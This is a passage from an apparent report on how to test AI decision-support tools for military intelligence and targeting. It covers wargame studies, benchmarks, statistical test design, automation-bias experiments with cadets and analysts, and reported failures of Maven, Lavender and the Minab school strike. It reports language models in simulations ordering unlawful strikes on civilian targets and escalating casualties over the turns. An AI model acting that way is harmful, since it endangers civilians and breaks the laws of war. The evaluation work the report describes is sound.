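The comparison has serious weaknesses, though. The professionals had discussed the benefits of incremental development in class before the survey, but the models received no such lesson. This difference alone could explain much of the gap in strategy. None of the 31 people proposed the plan that the services eventually adopted. Last did not have individual answers, so the human scores are estimates from group totals.

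The scoring rules also count the same choice several times. An answer with the 48-month schedule and the $108,000 cost meets the main conditions for both "optimism bias" and "anchoring", and the schedule is also part of the definition of "planning fallacy". The high rates on these measures are therefore closer to one finding than to three. Last also miscounts optimism bias, recording it in 231 runs when only 219 runs included the 48-month schedule that the definition requires.

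These objections do not undermine the finding that the models answered uniformly. Seven models from five companies gave the same answer 210 times in a row and did not use an independent estimate that roughly half of the people used. A staff that consulted several of these models for a second opinion would have received the same answer from each.

### Legal and moral risk in simulated wars

Experts can disagree about the best plan and still agree that some plans are unacceptable. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) uses that fact to test models without defining a correct decision. In each simulation, one model plays all six countries in an air conflict for 14 turns. Each country can take three actions a turn from a menu of 30, which includes five strikes on military targets, five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five on dual-use targets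 such as bridges and power stations.

Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models, all now old, and counted the strikes. Each civilian or dual-use target had a casualty value averaged from three historical attacks. These values ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area.

| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
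| 95% confidence interval | 2.03 to 4.91 | 0.41 to 2.59 | 0.11 to 1.69 |
| Simulations with any civilian strike | about two-thirds | about one-third | about one-sixth |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

Attacking civilians is illegal under the laws of war, so even the lowest figure, LLaMA's 3.47, is alarming. Six countries with three actions a turn can take up to 252 actions in a simulation, and a program that picked at random would order about 42 civilian strikes. LLaMA's figure is about 1.4 percent of the 252-action maximum. That rate may seem small for a single decision, but LLaMA still ordered at least one unlawful attack in most of its simulations.

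The average casualty value of the civilian and dual-use strikes also rose during the simulations, from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, a trend that single questions would have missed. A standard for software that advises a staff throughout a crisis should therefore require tests as long as a crisis.

Drinkall acknowledges that half the options on the menu are strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and that the study has no human baseline. Nobody knows how many civilian strikes officers would order in the same game. The results are better for comparing models than for predicting how any of them would behave in a war, but in the count of civilian strikes, only the difference between LLaMA and Gemini is statistically reliable.

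Other tests use direct questions about the law. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 21 models with 519 prompts based on the law of war, US rules of engagement and military ethics rules, and found systematic failures. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine models on military decisions and found severe gaps that earlier benchmarks had missed.

### Benchmarks built on intelligence work

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare systems. Several from 2026 use material similar to what analysts handle. *GeopoliticalQA* (2026) contains 5,525 questions and answers drawn from 415 policy briefs, intelligence assessments and similar reports. It tests whether a system can find and use what a report contains, so a system with a perfect score could still mislead an analyst if the report is wrong. *SALUTE* (2026), a benchmark for defence, includes tasks on what an analyst should examine to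 judge the military significance of an event.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) based *CyberThreat-Eval* on the work of analysts who investigate computer attacks, from sorting incoming reports to searching for more evidence and drafting the result. They object that older tests use multiple-choice questions, which analysts rarely face, and score answers by their word overlap with a reference answer rather than by whether they include details a security team could act on.

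Two university projects found similar weaknesses in how models express uncertainty. The University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026) describes a study that graded Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot on the official US tradecraft standards and compared them with human analysts. The models struggled to describe the quality of sources, express uncertainty, and separate facts from assumptions and judgements. They did best at considering alternatives, showing relevance and arguing clearly. An agency that averaged all the standards into one grade could miss these weaknesses, because high marks for argument would offset low marks for sourcing.

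The University of Virginia's *Testing Time* presents BEDTime, which tests how well models recognise, tell apart and describe time series, such as daily counts of ships in a port. Of the 13 models tested, the popular language-only ones did worst. The models also had trouble stating their uncertainty and documenting how they had reached an answer.

There is especially little evidence on how often AI systems invent facts. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of research on systems that analyse public information, found only one measurement, which was 4 percent of answers. The survey concludes that the research so far does not justify letting these systems work on their own.

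### How much a score can prove

To support a standard, a test has to make it unlikely that the system's true performance is below the required level. A score above that level is not enough by itself. Three calculations show roughly how much testing this takes.

Suppose a system labels 72 of 100 images correctly. The standard error, which measures how far a result typically strays from the true value by chance, is

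√(0.72 × 0.28 / 100) ≈ 0.045

A 95 percent confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors, or 8.8 percentage points, in each direction, from roughly 63 to 81 percent. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small samples, runs from 62.5 to 80 percent. If many agencies ran such tests, about 95 percent of their intervals would contain the true accuracy. Testing 400 images instead of 100 would halve the interval's width.

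Testing several classes at once, as in the earlier example of ten types of tank, raises the chance that at least one confidence interval excludes the true value. If the results are independent, the chance that all ten 95 percent intervals contain the true values is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. The agency can use 99.5 percent intervals instead, since 0.995¹⁰ is about 95 percent. Those intervals are wider, and restoring the original width takes about twice as many images per class. Drinkall adjusted for multiple comparisons for the same reason.

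Showing that failures are rare takes far more trials. By the same reasoning that required a system to find 59 of 59 launchers to show 95 percent recall, a system that fails 1 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 independent trials without a failure (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). A perfect record in 300 trials is therefore still consistent with a failure rate near 1 percent, or about five bad entries a day on a daily list of 500 target nominations. After n trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95 percent confidence is about 3/n, so ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

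The Air Force reported that its team saw no hallucinations in the third DASH event. This result is hard to interpret because if the team checked 50 plans, for example, the true rate could still be nearly 6 percent.

All three calculations assume independent trials, but AI makes it easy to produce many trials that aren't independent. In the second DASH event, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. A tool that misunderstands a problem will probably get most of its 300 solutions wrong. If the correlation between solutions to the same problem is 0.5, the formula for equivalent independent forecasters counts each set of 300 as about two independent solutions, and all 6,000 as about 40. Last's 240 runs likewise measure how consistently eight models answer one case, and provide almost no information on how the models would plan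 other missiles.

### Showing that a system is no worse than people

A small test will often find "no significant difference" between a system and people even when the difference is large. That result is commonly mistaken for proof that the system matches people. The Air Force's phrase "on par" could mean that the two scores were nearly equal or that the test was too small to tell them apart.

A non-inferiority test avoids the mistake. Before testing, the agency sets a margin, the largest shortfall from the human baseline it will accept. The system passes only if the whole confidence interval for its shortfall lies below the margin.

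Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points. Analysts find 160 of 200 launchers, or 80 percent, and the system finds 156 of another 200, or 78 percent. The difference of −2 points has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −10 to +6. It is not statistically significant, but the system fails because it could be about 10 points worse, which is more than the margin allows. With 2,000 launchers in each group and the same percentages, the interval would run from about −4.5 to +0.5, and the system would pass. Giving the analysts and the system the same images usually allows a smaller test, because differences in image difficulty then cancel out.

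The margin should depend on how much harm the errors would do. If 100 launchers appear each month, a margin of 5 points allows up to five extra misses a month. That might be acceptable for a tool that frees hundreds of analyst hours, but it would be hard to defend for missile warning. An agency that wants the system to outperform its analysts can require the whole interval to lie above zero, or above some minimum gain.

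A margin relative to a human baseline is a weak test when that baseline is poor. With a margin of 5 points against the crews in the third DASH event, a tool could pass even if fewer than half of its plans were valid. The standard should also set an absolute minimum in such cases.

### Whether the test resembles the work

Even a very large test can measure the wrong thing. *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organisation, argues that commercial benchmarks do not represent strategic work. Many consist of fixed questions with clean data and clear answers. In war, information is incomplete, the situation changes, and an adversary tries to hide its intentions. A good plan must also balance risks to the force and to the mission, obey the law, and fit political aims that may shift. CSIS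 contrasts strategic work with a benchmark of software repairs, where each solved problem has a price.

CSIS also searched a large archive of research papers and found that the number of studies of language-model benchmarks grew from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025. Only about 2 percent concerned defence, and most of those dealt with cyberattacks and biological threats. The narrow range of subjects matters more than the low share, because 2 percent of 8,208 is still more than 160 studies and the count would miss classified tests.

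The criticism applies more strongly to planning than to transcription, because an exam of general knowledge is not a fair guide to whether a system can plan a campaign. A commercial test of Arabic transcription may be a fair guide to how well a system will transcribe intercepted Arabic calls, provided the test recordings are as noisy as the calls. CSIS suggests testing systems for planning as one would test a junior staff officer, by how well they interpret a commander's intent and cope with ambiguity. It also calls for simulations that reproduce the stress and broken communications of real operations, and for "uplift" studies that compare how well people do the same task with and without AI.

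Tests on classified data are more realistic, but certifying new software for classified networks can take months. The DASH organisers therefore used unclassified data, which let six companies take part. A sensible compromise is to screen many tools on unclassified problems, then test the best few on real data with the people who would use them.

### Deception, new conditions and updates

CSIS lists detecting deception among the abilities that nobody measures systematically. It is hard to test because the tester needs cases where the truth is known. Those are mostly deceptions that were eventually uncovered, and the famous ones may be in a language model's training data. An agency can instead have a team write false reports and plant them among real ones. The test should also include cases without deception, because a system that labeled every case deceptive would detect all the false reports.

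The usual statistics also do not hold against an enemy. Suppose one image in 10,000 contains a camouflage pattern that defeats a detector. A random test of 300 images has a 3 percent chance of including the pattern, but an enemy who discovers it can use it everywhere. If a skilled team fails to fool the system in 300 attempts, that is useful evidence about the team's methods, but it does not show that an enemy would succeed at most 1 percent of the time.

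New conditions raise a similar problem, because no test can sample circumstances that nobody has thought of. Testers can still estimate how much a system's performance drops when conditions change. For example, they can train a detector on images from nine regions, test it on images from a tenth, and repeat this until each region has been left out once. If recall is 92 percent in familiar regions and averages 75 percent in unfamiliar ones, the agency has a rough idea of what recall to expect in the next war. It can then require analysts to take over in a new region until the system has passed a test there.

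A test result applies to one version of a system, with its instructions and data sources, so an update can make the result invalid. In Last's study, Opus never chose an incremental plan, while Sonnet, a model from the same company and generation, chose one in 30 percent of its runs. An agency that replaced one with the other might see its software's advice change even if the new model was better on most benchmarks. If a supplier can change the model without notice, the agency does not know whether it is still using the approved system.

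Ish and colleagues recommend continuing to collect test data after deployment and checking whether people still use the system as planned. The agency should compare results on individual items as well as the total score. A new version might answer 92 of 100 items correctly, up from 90, by fixing eight old errors and making six new ones, and analysts who had learned where the old version failed would not expect the new errors. Some test items should be new each time, because developers who see the same items repeatedly will fit the system to them.

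The agency also needs to compare each version with the original human baseline. If it compares each version only with the previous one and allows recall to drop 2 points each time, ten updates could lower recall by 20 points without any version failing the test.

Retesting each new model takes a lot of expert time. If experts need 20 minutes to mark a plan, marking 300 plans takes 100 hours, and suppliers may release several new models a year. For high-risk uses, an agency may do better to keep one tested version and replace it only when the expected improvement justifies another full test.

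## Experiments with people who use AI advice

In decision support, a person decides which of the system's outputs to accept and which to overturn, so the final error rate depends on the reviewer as well as the software. Psychologists call it automation bias when a reviewer accepts output she should have questioned, and algorithm aversion when she rejects output she should have used.

Suppose an AI system mislabels 5 percent of satellite images, and a person working alone would mislabel 3 percent. If a reviewer corrects 80 percent of the system's errors and never changes a correct label, 1 percent of the final labels are wrong. If she tends to defer to the system and corrects only 30 percent of its errors, 3.5 percent are wrong, which is worse than the person working alone. The reviewer has to correct at least 40 percent of the system's errors for the two together to do as well as that person.

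Real reviewers also overturn some correct labels. If e is the system's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and w the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overturns, then

team error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

If the careful reviewer overturns 2 percent of the correct labels, the team's error rate rises from 1 percent to 2.9 percent, and the team loses almost all of its advantage over the unaided person. Wrongly overturned labels matter more as the software improves. With a system that errs on only 1 percent of images, the same reviewer would raise the error rate to about 2.2 percent. The agency would make fewer errors by accepting every label without review, though it might still want the reviewer if the errors she catches are much worse than the ones she adds.

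### Comparing teams with people and AI alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations beat people alone by a Hedges' g of 0.64, a medium to large effect. Hedges' g is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. But the combinations did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). So even if an agency shows that its analysts do better with a system than without it, the system might do better still on its own.

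The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat both, by an average of 0.46 over people alone. When the AI was better, adding people made the results worse by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI for both.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
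|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

They suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who judges 55 percent of hotel reviews correctly does barely better than chance, so she has little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

This is awkward for an agency that buys a system because it outperforms the analysts and then keeps an analyst in charge as a safeguard. A person made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the combinations in the analysis. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, warns that just placing a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. She cites US Navy F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches because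 manual corrections make a crash more likely.

The average is still a poor prediction for any particular team, because the results varied far more than chance would explain. It may also exaggerate the shortfall, because choosing the better of two scores after the fact tends to favour a lucky one. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, when AI was much weaker than it is now, and many participants were students or online workers. About 85 percent of the results came from choices among fixed options. On tasks such as writing, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone, but the gain was not statistically significant.

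Vaccaro and colleagues suggest giving the AI only the parts of a task that it does better than people. Only three of the experiments divided the work in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to rely on. An agency could test the idea by having software count the vehicles at a base while an analyst works out why they are there, instead of having both judge the same image.

### The aircraft identification experiments

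Few experiments on automation bias have used military tasks. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave an aircraft identification task to 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. In each of ten timed rounds, participants used features such as the tail's shape to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. A supposed teammate, either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, then usually offered an opinion, and participants could change their answers. The instructions said either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that it was still in training. The researchers randomly chose whether the advice was right, so it was right about half the time under either description.

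Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate was 20 percent among people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 percent among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion to AI among novices, overconfidence among people who know a little, and better judgement among people who know a lot. The switching rate is weak evidence for that interpretation because it doesn't separate changes for the better from changes for the worse. Some switching was clearly sensible, since people who had got all five practice rounds wrong switched more than 25 percent of the time when advised by an AI, compared with 18 percent for those with perfect practice scores.

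*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports on the same experiment with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 took part, in return for a tiny amount of course credit. The comparison group was 702 people from the earlier nine-country survey, all aged 25 or under with some university education. After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant had five easier rounds and five harder ones, with 10 or 7 seconds to look at an aircraft whose features were partly or wholly hidden. Kahn and colleagues measured mistaken reliance only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice.

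| Share of rounds in which participants switched | Cadets | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| After any advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| After advice from an AI algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| After advice from a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Adviser described as extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Adviser described as still in training | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| To wrong AI advice, easier rounds, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% |

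The last row adjusts for age, sex, practice score, and background and trust in AI. Its confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 percent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the comparison group, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper also gives unadjusted figures of 3.9 and 9.0 percent, which are lower mainly because they appear to include rounds in which the AI was right. On both measures, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the comparison group. The overall switching rates are less certain because they are listed as 14 and 23 percent in the paper's summary statistics, with no explanation for the discrepancy.

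Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response to the descriptions as a sign of well-calibrated trust, because the cadets cared more about how much testing an adviser had undergone than about whether it was a machine. But the experiment's "extensively tested" advisers were wrong as often as the others, and the cadets had little chance to find that out. The result shows that the cadets respond to claims about testing, which is useful if the claims are true but could leave them vulnerable to a supplier that exaggerates its testing.

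The comparison group was also much worse at the task. Its members got 52 percent of the practice rounds right, about the same as guessing between two answers, while the cadets got 77 percent. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, even if it turns out to be wrong, so some of what looks like automation bias may have been a reasonable response to lack of skill. The gap remained after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

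But the cadets' greater skill probably also gave them more opportunities to be misled, because only people whose first answer is right can switch to a wrong one. If first answers were right as often as during practice, the cadets gave up a right answer about 11 percent of the time when the AI contradicted it, and the comparison group did so about 35 percent of the time.

Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training made the difference. The cadets were volunteers from one country, 72 percent of them men, and they took the survey three years after the comparison group, when AI was much more familiar. About 14 percent of the cadets answered both questions on AI knowledge correctly, compared with less than 0.3 percent of the original 9,000 people.

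The paper also puts algorithm aversion at about 45 percent in both groups and concludes that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The figure is probably far too high, because it apparently includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. The number of rounds used to calculate it matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. A cadet who keeps an answer the AI agreed with has not rejected advice. A fair measure would count only rounds in which correct advice contradicted a wrong first answer.

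Aversion to automated advice can still be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### Experiments with soldiers and working analysts

There is less evidence from practising analysts. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* describes human oversight as the safeguard that researchers on public-information analysis propose most often but evaluate least. Even a careful design with checkpoints for human review did not include a test of whether analysts caught errors at those checkpoints.

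*The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the more realistic experiments. Twenty-nine German soldiers from a master's programme in intelligence had 30 minutes to brief a commander on the 2017 poison gas attack in Khan Shaykhun, Syria, using 50 news articles. Fourteen had AI search, automatic summaries and automatic labelling of names and places, while the other fifteen had a keyword search. The researchers scored both groups against answers from seven experienced analysts.

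The soldiers with AI scored more than 6.5 points higher on average, and their probability estimates were closer to the experts'. The gains came on questions with short factual answers. The AI made no significant difference on questions that required an argument from conflicting evidence. It also did not make the soldiers more confident in their judgements.

The experts took an average of 3 hours and 49 minutes, and Nitzl and colleagues suggest that the difference between this and the 30-minute limit indicates a time saving. This is weak evidence because the researchers chose the limit, and both groups did worse on the later questions as time ran out. The software mainly helped the soldiers find and read relevant articles. The experiment therefore supports using such tools for search, but it provides little evidence about whether soldiers would notice a wrong assessment written by an AI.

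Extra information can also make professionals less accurate. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) found that financial analysts' forecasts became less accurate after the introduction of a specialised AI platform. Forecasts by a machine-learning model showed no significant decline, which suggests that forecasting had not simply become harder. The platform may have given analysts more material than they could attend to. However, the study was not a randomised experiment, and earlier research on Italy's one-month ban on ChatGPT suggested that AI improved accuracy. An agency should check whether a new tool gives its analysts more or less to read.

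### What helps people catch errors

The aircraft experiments measured errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice. In an error of omission, the system fails to raise an alarm and the person misses the problem too.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which radiologists missed more cancers when AI wrongly cleared the mammograms. Their median recall on these mammograms fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it, and they spent less time looking at the cancers. The test set had 60 mammograms, including 14 on which the AI missed a cancer, according to Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. At those recall rates, a typical radiologist would find about ten of the 14 cancers without AI and five or six with it. A test of a human-AI team that includes only items the system flags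 would not detect this effect.

People tend to check less carefully when a system is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) repeats an argument by Zerilli and others that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable. An upgrade can make a team less accurate. For example, if a new version halves the error rate from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, but the reviewer relaxes and catches 50 percent of the errors instead of 80 percent, the share of items with uncaught errors rises from 1 percent to 1.25 percent. But if the new version errs on only 0.1 percent of items, the team does better than before even if the reviewer catches nothing.

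**Time.** These experiments do not show how quickly reviewers' performance falls when they have less time per item. Horowitz and Kahn found that participants switched their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds differed in both viewing time and how much of the aircraft was hidden, so either could explain the increase. An agency should therefore test reviewers at the pace they will have to keep up on a busy day.

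Participants in the aircraft experiments had to answer before they saw any advice, which probably made them less likely to defer to it because they had an answer of their own to defend. An analyst who opens an image with a box already drawn around a "launcher" has not yet given an answer, so the cadets' 8.3 percent may understate how often officers would follow wrong advice from a system that shows its answer first. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti which found that the most effective designs make users question and independently verify the output. Doing this for every item would use up much of the time the software saves. Hiding the system's answer on a random tenth of the items until the analyst has recorded her own would take less time.

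**Displayed uncertainty.** A system can help a reviewer by showing which of its outputs are most likely to be wrong. For example, a system might err on 50 of 1,000 images and mark 200 as uncertain, including 40 of the 50 errors. An analyst with time to check 200 images would see 40 errors if she checked the marked ones, and about 10 if she chose at random. But if the marks lead her to trust the system completely on the other 800, she will miss the 10 errors among them.

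Evidence on whether it helps to tell users how uncertain an AI system is remains mixed. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025) reviews research on uncertainty in AI output. In one experiment, a system highlighted cases on which experts were likely to disagree and gave arguments for each answer, and experts then reviewed more of the contentious cases. In another, people lost less trust after a failure if the system had disclosed its uncertainty beforehand. However, intelligence analysts interpreted uncertainty inconsistently, whether it was shown in words or graphics. Dreslin and Baweja recommend explaining why a system is uncertain, and have proposed interviewing analysts to learn how they use such information.

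Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing either the AI's confidence or an explanation had no significant effect on team performance. *From Text to Trust* (2025) found that analysis written by a language model did not significantly change people's accuracy or their reliance on a separate AI's predictions. Displaying uncertainty can help only if the numbers are well calibrated and the reviewer has time to act on them. An agency should test such displays with its own analysts before counting them as a safeguard.

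Specific training seems to help, at least briefly. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, asked 32 US intelligence analysts to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. Before training, the analysts were right 72 percent of the time, about as often as members of the public in earlier research. A 30-minute lesson on telltale signs, such as waxy skin and inconsistent shadows, raised their accuracy by 9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4).

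Most of the gain came from analysts recognising real photographs as real. Earlier courses had often made people more suspicious of everything, and a reviewer with that tendency would overturn more correct outputs. But the analysts took the second test immediately after the lesson, and they improved clearly only on portraits. They also had no AI adviser, so the experiment shows that analysts can learn to spot the marks of AI-generated images, but not that they would resist a confident wrong recommendation.

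### Measuring the team

A standard for a human-machine team needs at least these measures, all from the same set of items:

- the error rates of the people alone, the system alone and the team, with misses and false positives counted separately
- the share of the system's errors that the team catches
- the share of the system's correct outputs that the team wrongly overturns
- the time spent on each item at a realistic workload.

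*From Text to Trust* defines two similar measures. Overreliance is the share of the AI's wrong decisions that the person agrees with, and underreliance is the share of its correct decisions that the person disagrees with. In the satellite example, the careful reviewer's overreliance is 20 percent and the deferential reviewer's is 70 percent.

People who show high overreliance may be deferring to the system, or they might have made the same mistakes alone. If a person errs on 3 percent of images and her errors are unrelated to the system's, she would catch about 97 percent of the system's errors by judging the images independently. A reviewer who catches only 30 percent is either deferring or finding the same images difficult. To find out which, the agency can have similar analysts judge those images without the software. It can then address deference by changing the training or the display,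 or shared difficulty by getting better images or using a different sensor.

A good system's errors take a long time to collect because they are rare. Finding 50 takes about 1,000 items if the system errs on 5 percent of them, and about 10,000 if it errs on 0.5 percent. An agency can speed this up by planting known errors among real items, as long as it removes them before anyone acts on them. It should plant them infrequently, since frequent errors would make reviewers more alert than they normally are.

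Users' approval is a poor substitute for these measures. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) followed analysts working with an AI companion at a centre that monitors computer networks for attacks. The companion's reasoning influenced the analysts, so their opinions could not serve as an independent check on its accuracy. They also chose which alerts to show it, and may have chosen those they expected it to handle well. The study suggests hiring other analysts to redo some of the cases.

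Laboratory tests with invented scenarios leave out much of what shapes decisions at work. A cadet who misidentified an aircraft in a 12-minute survey caused no deaths, and she had no commander waiting for an answer, no colleague to consult and no months of experience with how the system behaves. Kahn and colleagues also point out that an organisation can instruct staff, through its procedures, to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who follows them will make the same mistakes as one with automation bias, but training her to be more sceptical will not help much if she is still required to accept the output.

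Short experiments also cannot show how skills change over years. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that writing with AI may reduce the exchanges with mentors through which junior analysts learn to reason and develop judgement. If so, a team could pass its test this year and catch fewer errors in five years, even with the same software. An agency could detect this by having analysts do a sample of their work without AI each year and comparing the results with the original human baseline.

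## Reports from deployed systems and real failures

US forces have used AI to find targets in operations since late 2017, so some of the evidence about its errors comes from combat, where the pressure and consequences are real, rather than from experiments. But the published accuracy figures come with almost no description of the tests behind them, and much of what the public knows about failures comes from anonymous officials.

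### Maven's reported accuracy

The most widely quoted figure for a deployed system is that Maven identifies about 60 percent of objects correctly, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Military Times repeated both numbers after the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, and added that Maven's rate drops below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. It credited the figures to Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report. That report, published by Katrina Manson in February, dealt largely with the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. As usually quoted, it compared how often the software and the corps's soldiers recognised a tank, and the drop below 30 percent occurred in snow.

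The 60 percent figure is best treated as historical, because developers have had nearly three years since then to improve the software. No newer public figure seems to exist. Maven has also grown into a platform that combines more than 150 data sources, so a single recognition rate could not describe it.

The 60 percent figure is hard to interpret, even as a record of past performance. If it is recall, the software missed 40 of every 100 tanks; if it is precision, 40 of every 100 things it called tanks were something else. Missed tanks matter little to analysts who still search the images themselves, but a false detection could put a farm truck on a target list. It is also unclear from the published numbers who decided what was really a tank, whether the soldiers saw the same images as the software, or how long they had to look.

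The software could still be worth using even if it scored 60 and the soldier scored 84. If both figures are recall on the same images and the errors are independent, the soldier and the software together would miss 6.4 percent of the tanks (0.16 × 0.40), compared with 16 percent for the soldier alone. Most of that gain would disappear if snow and camouflage hid the same tanks from both.

Military Times also describes an experimental Air Force targeting system that was poorly calibrated: in real conditions in 2021, it was right about 25 percent of the time but reported 90 percent confidence. Daniel Simpson, then a major general and the Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, blamed the training data. The original account in Defense One explained that the system had learned from images taken at a slant and then received images taken from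 almost directly overhead.

### Lavender's 10 percent

Lavender is an Israeli system that ranks people in Gaza by a risk score. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Yuval Abraham, for an April 2024 investigation in *+972 Magazine*, that intelligence staff had checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found about 90 percent correct. The army then approved wide use of the system, about two weeks into the war. At its peak, Lavender had marked some 37,000 people as suspected militants. The Israeli military disputes this account.

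The military replied that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Abraham's sources said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to check that it was a man. The military did not give a different error rate, and outsiders cannot establish how much checking officers did.

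If the sources are right, 10 percent of the people marked were not militants, so precision was about 90 percent. Recall is unknown because nobody reported how many militants the system missed. Ten percent of the 37,000 people marked is 3,700 people. Gaza had more than two million residents, nearly all of them not militants, so the same result implies a false positive rate of about 0.17 percent and a specificity above 99.8 percent. The result can sound very different depending on the metric, and a supplier could truthfully advertise the specificity instead of the 10 percent error rate.

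The sample was large enough to be informative. If the staff checked 300 people and found 270 correct, the 95 percent confidence interval for precision would be about 87 to 93 percent, or roughly 2,500 to 5,000 people wrongly marked. The larger uncertainty is about what counted as correct. The staff presumably judged each person from other intelligence files, which could contain the same mistakes as the data that Lavender used. They also needed a definition of a militant, and Abraham's sources said that the number of people marked depended on the threshold the army set. Precision measured at one threshold would not hold after the army lowered the threshold, because the people added would be those with weaker evidence against them.

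The 90 percent figure also measures only whether the target was correctly identified. According to Abraham's sources, early in the war the army accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on one junior militant. The military answered that it weighs expected civilian harm separately for each strike. Whatever the real limit was, a strike that killed the right man and his neighbours would count as a success. Nobody has published how often Israeli officers picked the wrong person before they had the software, so a 10 percent error rate might be better or worse than the old process. Either way, with 37,000 names and 20 seconds of review for each, the total number of wrong nominations would be very large.

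### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Death tolls differ. *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* (Straight Arrow News) gives Iranian state media's count of at least 168 children and 14 teachers, and Amnesty International's count of 156 people, including 120 children. Human Rights Watch (2026) matched some names on lists of the dead with details on body bags and caskets.

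Public evidence also shows that the building was visibly a school. In satellite images from 2013, it was in the same compound as a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. By 2016, a fence separated the two and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings. The school also had a website.

The evidence of American responsibility is nearly as strong. The New York Times (2026) assembled satellite images and verified videos that point to a precision strike around the time US forces were attacking the base. In September, United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. In June, President Trump said, "I don't think it was us" (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon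 release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

Almost everything known about how the school came to be on a target list comes from anonymous officials. The best-supported part of their account concerns old data. *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in the Los Angeles Times, says that an analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019 using a tool that was not connected to the official targeting database, and that the remark never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several more times in later years without correcting the database. According to The New York Times, targeting officials were using seven-year-old images.

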